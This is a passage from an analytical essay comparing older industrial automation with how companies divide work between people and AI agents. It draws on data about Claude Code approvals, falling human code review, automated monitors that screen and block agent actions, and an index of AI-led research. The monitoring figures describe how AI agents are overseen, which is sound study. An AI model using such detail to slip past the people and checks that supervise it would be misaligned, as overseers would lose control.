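The teams limited the number of steps for reasons of technical feasibility: the problems were complex, the agents' planning was unpredictable and long runs took too much time. When practitioners ranked their priorities, 38% put core technical performance first and only 3% put governance first.

A fixed workflow is still a deliberate division of work that somebody wrote down in code. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, on the website of the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes scoring an agent's autonomy by inspecting the code that runs it, without running the agent. But the code records what the developers decided, not how they decided it. Pan and colleagues found that teams were adapting existing business processes, so many probably inherited their allocation, much as reactor designers justified only the changes from earlier plants. The study doesn't report how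 many teams had consulted a written scheme, so it is indirect evidence for the prediction.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives clearer evidence that defaults have a strong effect at first and a weaker one later. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, asks the user to approve each action unless the user changes the settings. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%, though even these experienced users kept some manual approval in more than half of their sessions.

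Technical feasibility is a weaker explanation here. Anthropic measured how long Claude Code works before it stops, and the longest runs (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The increase was smooth, whereas run length should have jumped with each new model if the models' abilities alone determined it. Anthropic concludes that its models could handle more autonomy than people give them. Feasibility seems to set an upper limit, and most use stays far below it, with the median run lasting about 45 seconds.

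Neither study shows a written scheme having much influence on how work is divided between people and agents, but usage data would not reveal that influence if it existed. For example, if a bank's policy forbade full automatic approval, its programmers would look like unusually cautious users in Anthropic's figures.

### Tiers and scores

The current schemes are too new to show which kind will last longer, but there is some evidence of which kinds people use. To measure how much of its research Claude carries out, Anthropic chose a six-level scale from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. For its study of customers, it had Claude rate nearly a million agent actions from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, and it treats those ratings as rough comparisons, not precise measurements. Both examples describe allocations that already existed, so they provide little evidence of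 how companies choose one.

Some of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed use a numerical score to decide, case by case, whether a person does part of the work. A second AI model rates how much confidence each of the agent's answers deserves. Answers with low ratings go to an expert, and the team also checks a random sample of the others. Based on the older record, one would expect companies to abandon this sort of scoring.

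The prediction about tier lists could still hold despite this example, because the cut-off turns the score back into two tiers, and because the score rates a finished answer rather than a task's suitability for automation. But it is probably the least certain of the five predictions, because the reason behind it has weakened. Elaborate methods lost out partly because people had to spend days filling them in, and a model can now rate a million actions without that work. If detailed scores come to take almost no effort, tier lists lose their main advantage. They would keep a smaller advantage, since a manager can read three lines and argue with them.

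### Review and exceptions

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's records to analyse 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

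Developers started using AI at different times, so He and colleagues used a staggered difference-in-differences design. They compared each developer's monthly output before and after starting, and subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use had not changed. This removes stable differences between developers, which matters because the early adopters were already much more productive than the rest. It can't rule out that the keenest developers changed other habits in the same month that they adopted AI.

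The main estimate is that AI, at April 2026 levels of use, raised a developer's output to about 1.46 times its earlier level. The raw average per developer more than doubled, from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, but that increase also includes trends that affected everyone. The total volume of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled.

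| Share of pull requests | At first | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an AI system | about 19% | about 84% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |

Suppose there were 100 pull requests at first, and people reviewed 89 of them, leaving 11 that no person looked at. By the end there would be 310, with people reviewing about 211 and leaving about 99. People would be reviewing more than twice as many pull requests, but the number that no person looked at would have grown ninefold.

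The figures for review are weaker evidence than the estimate for output because they are company-wide trends with no comparison group. They also come from one company that did not limit spending on AI tools, so its volume of code probably grew faster than at most companies. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, which is somewhat reassuring about quality, but He and colleagues point out that this measure misses many defects and does not show whether the code will be hard to maintain.

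Extra review did fall on people, as the older record suggests, but the company then automated much of the review as well. The leftover principle can account for both results, because people keep a function only until somebody can automate it, but a prediction that fits any outcome is of little use. If human review keeps falling, the prediction will be wrong about review, and people will keep only the exceptions.

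Anthropic seems to be further along the same path. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review had become the constraint on the company's output by mid-2026. According to a stock-market filing cited in Rai's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September, and engineers were spending more of their time directing and reviewing.

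Machines also do most of the supervising there. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were active on the company's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. An automated monitor screened every action before the agent carried it out and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those, or one in 2,000, reached a person.

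Other findings fit the prediction less well, because people also spend time telling agents what they want. In Anthropic's study of Claude Code, the agent most often stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops), compared with 11% to ask for approval. Users most often interrupted the agent to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). Choosing an approach and explaining the context are closer to setting goals than to checking results.

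Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* describes a later Anthropic report on its own workforce, in which agents spent around 80% of their session time waiting for a person. Setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026, but this measure counts sessions and combines directing with supervising. None of these figures measures how people divide their hours, which would be needed to confirm or refute the prediction.

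Some people also returned to hands-on work. At the company that He and colleagues studied, managers wrote about 86% more code when they started using AI. This was the largest increase of any group, though managers had written little code before.

### Records for outside readers

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. Epoch AI's scale for this runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where it works with no person involved. At AL3, the AI does large portions of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and nothing the company measured had reached AL5.

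The index measures an allocation after the fact. Anthropic calculated it from Slack messages and other records of work by people and agents, so it resembles the reactor documents, which may have described decisions already made. The index shows who did the work, but not whether they were the right choice or did it well.

Anthropic's own models also made the ratings, as the company acknowledges, and the effect is hard to guess. When Anthropic checked some of Claude's ratings by hand in its study of customers, Claude was nearly always right when it said no person was involved, but it sometimes said a person was involved when none was. The same mistake in the index would understate Claude's share of the work. Crediting Claude with a colleague's idea from a long Slack discussion would overstate it.

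The existence of the index counts somewhat against the prediction. *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, in The Business Times, reports that the company says it will publish such figures regularly to show outsiders how quickly AI is building its successors. Neither a regulator nor an auditor seems to have demanded them. The figures were aimed at the public and governments, at a time of growing alarm about AI, so public pressure may be enough to produce a record. However, a company can stop publishing a voluntary index whenever the numbers become awkward.

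Outside reviewers can at least change a document. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed what an Anthropic risk report said about the dangers of automated research, then prepared an updated review based on the changes it expected Anthropic to make. The risk report was not an allocation scheme, however. A better report also doesn't prove that any agent lost a permission, and the nuclear documents left the same doubt.

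Anthropic also plans to let several outside organisations place evaluators inside the company, with access comparable to its employees' (Ghaffary, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*). They could check dates to test whether companies write their schemes after granting the permissions those schemes describe. Testing whether schemes need an outside reader at all would require comparing companies that have one with companies that don't.

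The outside reader's requirements matter too. In its February study, Anthropic argued that regulators should not require a person to approve every action, because this would cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic sells agents and would gain from looser rules, but the software company's records support its argument. People there approved about half of all pull requests without comment. A rule requiring approvals would produce records that could impress an auditor even if people had reviewed little of the work.

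### Scores and outcomes

A score is calibrated if it matches the actual success rate. If a company rates 100 tasks as 80% likely to succeed with an agent, about 80 should succeed. Somebody has to count the successes to check this.

Many teams lack the means to do this. Of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed, 15 had no benchmark, meaning a fixed set of tasks with known right answers. In the survey, only 39% had compared their agent with existing software or with people doing the work, and 26% said no meaningful comparison existed. The teams did run trials of competing versions, collect user feedback, and have people check the output. These methods can show whether one version of an agent is better than another, but not how often an agent succeeds at a given kind of task compared with a person. Some results also arrive very late. The team behind the insurance agent learns of a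 mistake when money is lost or a patient's approval is delayed.

Measured outcomes have often differed greatly from general impressions of AI. In the Remote Labor Index, agents attempt real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings and video animation, and human evaluators compare the results with a paid professional's work. Scale AI, which developed the index with the Center for AI Safety, reports that agents succeeded in 2.5% of projects in an early round, and contrasts this with AI's skill on isolated tasks. In Anthropic's Economic Index report of January 2026, the jobs that AI seemed able to take over also changed when the analysts weighted each task by how often Claude succeeded at it.

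The opinions of people who use agents every day are a poor substitute for measurement. Between August and October 2026, METR studied how much AI had sped up Anthropic's progress. *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, in the Argentine newspaper Diario Popular, reports an estimate of 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). In informal Slack polls, some employees thought the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast.

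The two figures measure different things. A researcher could write code much faster while the company's models improved only slightly faster, because other parts of the work limit progress. The size of the gap is still a reason not to treat staff impressions as data, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) had already pointed out how hard it is to get calibrated answers from such surveys. METR's estimate has its own weakness. Anthropic removed from the published version most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so readers have to trust METR's judgement.

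All this fits the prediction well, partly because it was a safe prediction, since few people would expect a guess to become accurate on its own. It is less certain that companies will keep guessing now that measurement is easier.

### Four differences from older systems

Companies can change an agent's permissions in minutes. Automating a hand-operated valve means fitting a motor, but giving an agent access to the payment system may take one setting. One of the main reasons the older methods had little effect was that they were applied too late. Timing matters much less for agents, because a company can still apply a scheme it writes after buying the agent. This weakens the prediction that written schemes will seldom decide what agents do. It also strengthens the prediction about records made afterwards, since a team that can change a permission so quickly has little reason to write a document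 first.

The people around the agent can't change as quickly. To return to its original 89% rate of human review, the software company would need people to review about 31% more pull requests, or 276 for every 211 they review now. Restoring the original share of reviews with comments would take 86% more such reviews. The company could change the rule in a minute, but it would then need enough reviewers to do the extra work. Changing the software can be slow as well. Pan and colleagues found that a newer model can break an existing workflow, so some teams keep old models running alongside the new ones.

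Logs give companies the kind of performance data that earlier designers lacked. Anthropic, for example, analysed about 400,000 sessions by some 235,000 people from a single product over about half a year. Such data weakens the prediction that scores will stay uncalibrated and removes one obstacle to detailed scores.

In the invoice example, the company let the agent make payments assuming it gets 99.9% of them right. If the true figure were 99.5%, each payment would cost £1.05 in total, compared with £0.90 for a person, and staff should make the payments again. Over 1,000 payments, the company would expect one error from an agent that is 99.9% accurate and five from one that is 99.5% accurate. If it suspected any agent that made three or more errors, it would catch the less accurate one about 88% of the time and wrongly suspect the more accurate one about 8% of the time. A design team in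 1983 could not have run this kind of check before its plant existed.

But the log records only that the agent sent 1,000 payments. Somebody still has to find out which of them were wrong, perhaps by waiting for suppliers to complain. This may be why so many teams in 2025 had no benchmark even though software easily records its own actions. Logs make it easier to measure errors, but a company still has to decide to measure them.

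The models' abilities also shift within months. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the example of CORE-Bench, which tests whether an AI system can reproduce a published paper's results. Success rates rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to the top of the scale fifteen months later. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* describes other tests that developers meant to be hard for years but AI systems mastered in months. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the newest models complete substantially more of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects than their predecessors did.

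A score that was accurate in spring may therefore be wrong by autumn. This strengthens the prediction about uncalibrated scores and reduces the advantage that logs provide. It also favours short tier lists, which a manager can revise in an hour, and makes a written scheme less likely to keep up with what agents do. But it weakens the prediction that people will end up doing the review, because machines are learning to review too.

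The division of work doesn't always move towards the machine. On Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, people had begun to hand over whole tasks more often than they worked through them with Claude, but Anthropic found that by November 2025 working together was again more common. New users or features may explain some of this change, but it is still hard to reconcile with models in which tasks only pass from people to machines.

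Users often allocate the work themselves while the agent is running. Designers decide most of the allocation for a control room operator, but someone using Claude Code can approve one action, let the next ten go ahead and then take over. As users gained experience, they approved fewer actions in advance and interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as active monitoring, but it could also mean that experienced users attempt harder tasks, which go wrong more often.

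Users' own choices about what to delegate strengthen the prediction that a company's written scheme will seldom determine what agents do, but weaken the part about product defaults, because users change them. They also complicate the prediction about review. On Anthropic's interface for outside software developers, a person appeared to be involved in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones, and both figures are probably too high. If people step back as tasks get harder, they review less where review would be most useful.

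When users decide from one minute to the next what an agent does, no document written in advance can describe the allocation accurately, and a record made afterwards from the logs may be better. A late date was a reason to suspect the nuclear documents, but an auditor of an agent's record would do better to check whether it came from the logs or from somebody's memory of what the agent was supposed to do.
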